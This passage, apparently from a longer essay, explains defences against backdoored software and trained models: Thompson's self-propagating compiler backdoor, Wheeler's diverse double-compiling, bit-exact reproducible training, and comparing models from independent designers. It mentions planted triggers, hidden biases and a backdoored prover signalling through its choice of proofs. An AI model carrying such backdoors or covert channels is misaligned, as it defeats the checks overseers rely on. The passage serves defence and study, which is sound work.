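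Some specialised products don't need a proof about their own code, because a program can check each of their answers. Theorem provers, which Drexler gives as an example of narrow but powerful specialists, are the clearest case. A backdoored theorem prover could refuse to answer, or send a message through its choice of valid proofs, but it couldn't get a false proof past a sound checker. No comparable program can check a contract translator's output. These narrower proofs also wouldn't rule out a standing bias in the X-ray reader, such as a slightly higher threshold for one maker's scanners.

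### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Comparing independent versions can reveal tampering without a specification. The classic example concerns compilers, the programs that turn human-readable source code into machine instructions. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so an existing compiler has to compile each new version. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained how this could hide a backdoor:

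1. Change the compiler so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that, when it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes to the new version.
3. Compile this altered compiler once, then restore the original source code.

The source code is now clean, but the compiler in use still contains both changes and copies them into every new version of itself that it compiles. Reading the source code of the compiler or the login program would not reveal either change.

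David A. Wheeler published a countermeasure in 2005 and developed it further in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. He called it diverse double-compiling. Let s be the compiler's source code, A the suspect compiler built from it, and T a second compiler from someone else. T(s) means the program that T produces from s. The test has three steps:

1. Compile the source code with the second compiler: B₁ = T(s).
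2. Compile the same source code with the result: B₂ = B₁(s).
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

B₁ usually differs from A, because different compilers translate the same source code into different instructions. But if A hasn't been tampered with, both are translations of s, so they behave in the same way and should produce identical files when they compile s. If A contains Thompson's changes and T doesn't, B₂ won't contain them and will therefore differ from A.

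T only has to be free of tampering that affects this test. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate attack. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code. People still have to look for malicious code, but they can do so by reading the source.

### Why trained models rarely match

For a trained model, the recipe plays the role of the source code and the training software that of the compiler. Two training runs of the same recipe usually give different weights, even when nobody has tampered with anything. Different random numbers are the obvious cause, but runs can differ even with the same ones, because computers round numbers and the order of the operations affects the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,

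(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds the 1 away before the subtraction. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different processors add them in different orders. Training carries the resulting small rounding differences into every later step. A compiler works mainly with whole numbers and symbols, so it can more easily produce the same file twice.

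Two training runs can match exactly if the training software controls the arithmetic. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models with extra precision, rounded the intermediate results, and shared information about how to round numbers close to a boundary. They obtained identical weights on three types of graphics processor for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million, both of which are larger than the hospital's reader.

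Arun and colleagues fix the order of the arithmetic instead. This slowed the training of a language model with about a billion weights by around 60%. Their system uses exact matching to settle disputes. The client gives the same recipe to two companies, which both record fingerprints of the model as they train it. If the final models differ, a referee finds the first training step at which the fingerprints disagree, and then the first operation within that step. The referee repeats only that operation to see which company got it wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

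The client gets the correct result if at least one of the companies is honest. With two companies and 60% slower training, the total computing time is about 3.2 times that of a normal run. That is far less than a cryptographic proof would take, and the hospital doesn't need to own any powerful computers.

These methods make a version of Wheeler's test possible for recipes. The designer writes the recipe, the hospital supplies the random numbers, and two companies with no connection to the designer each train the reader. If their weights match, the hospital can be fairly confident that neither company changed anything, but the match doesn't show that the recipe itself is harmless. The companies should use training software that the designer didn't write, because faulty software could add the same backdoor to both copies, much as Thompson's compiler did.

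### Comparing different designs

A second designer could write its own recipe, which would also give some protection against hidden choices in the first one. But the two readers would then differ in nearly every weight for innocent reasons, so the hospital could compare only their answers. Drexler's case for diversity depends on such comparisons, which work only if the suppliers are independent.

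People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program from one specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people get them wrong in similar ways. Two AI designers trained on much of the same text could have even more mistakes in common.

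Shared mistakes matter less when the aim is to find a planted trigger, because a second designer without the first one's key would build a reader that usually disagreed with the first reader on an altered image. A standing bias is harder to find this way, because even two honestly built readers might treat one maker's images differently if their training data or designs differed. A third opinion would help only if the hospital had diagnoses it could trust.

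Comparing purchasing agents is harder still, because two honest agents could choose different suppliers for good reasons, such as a lower price or faster delivery. Staff would have to investigate many of those disagreements and might end up doing much of the work the hospital bought the agent to do.
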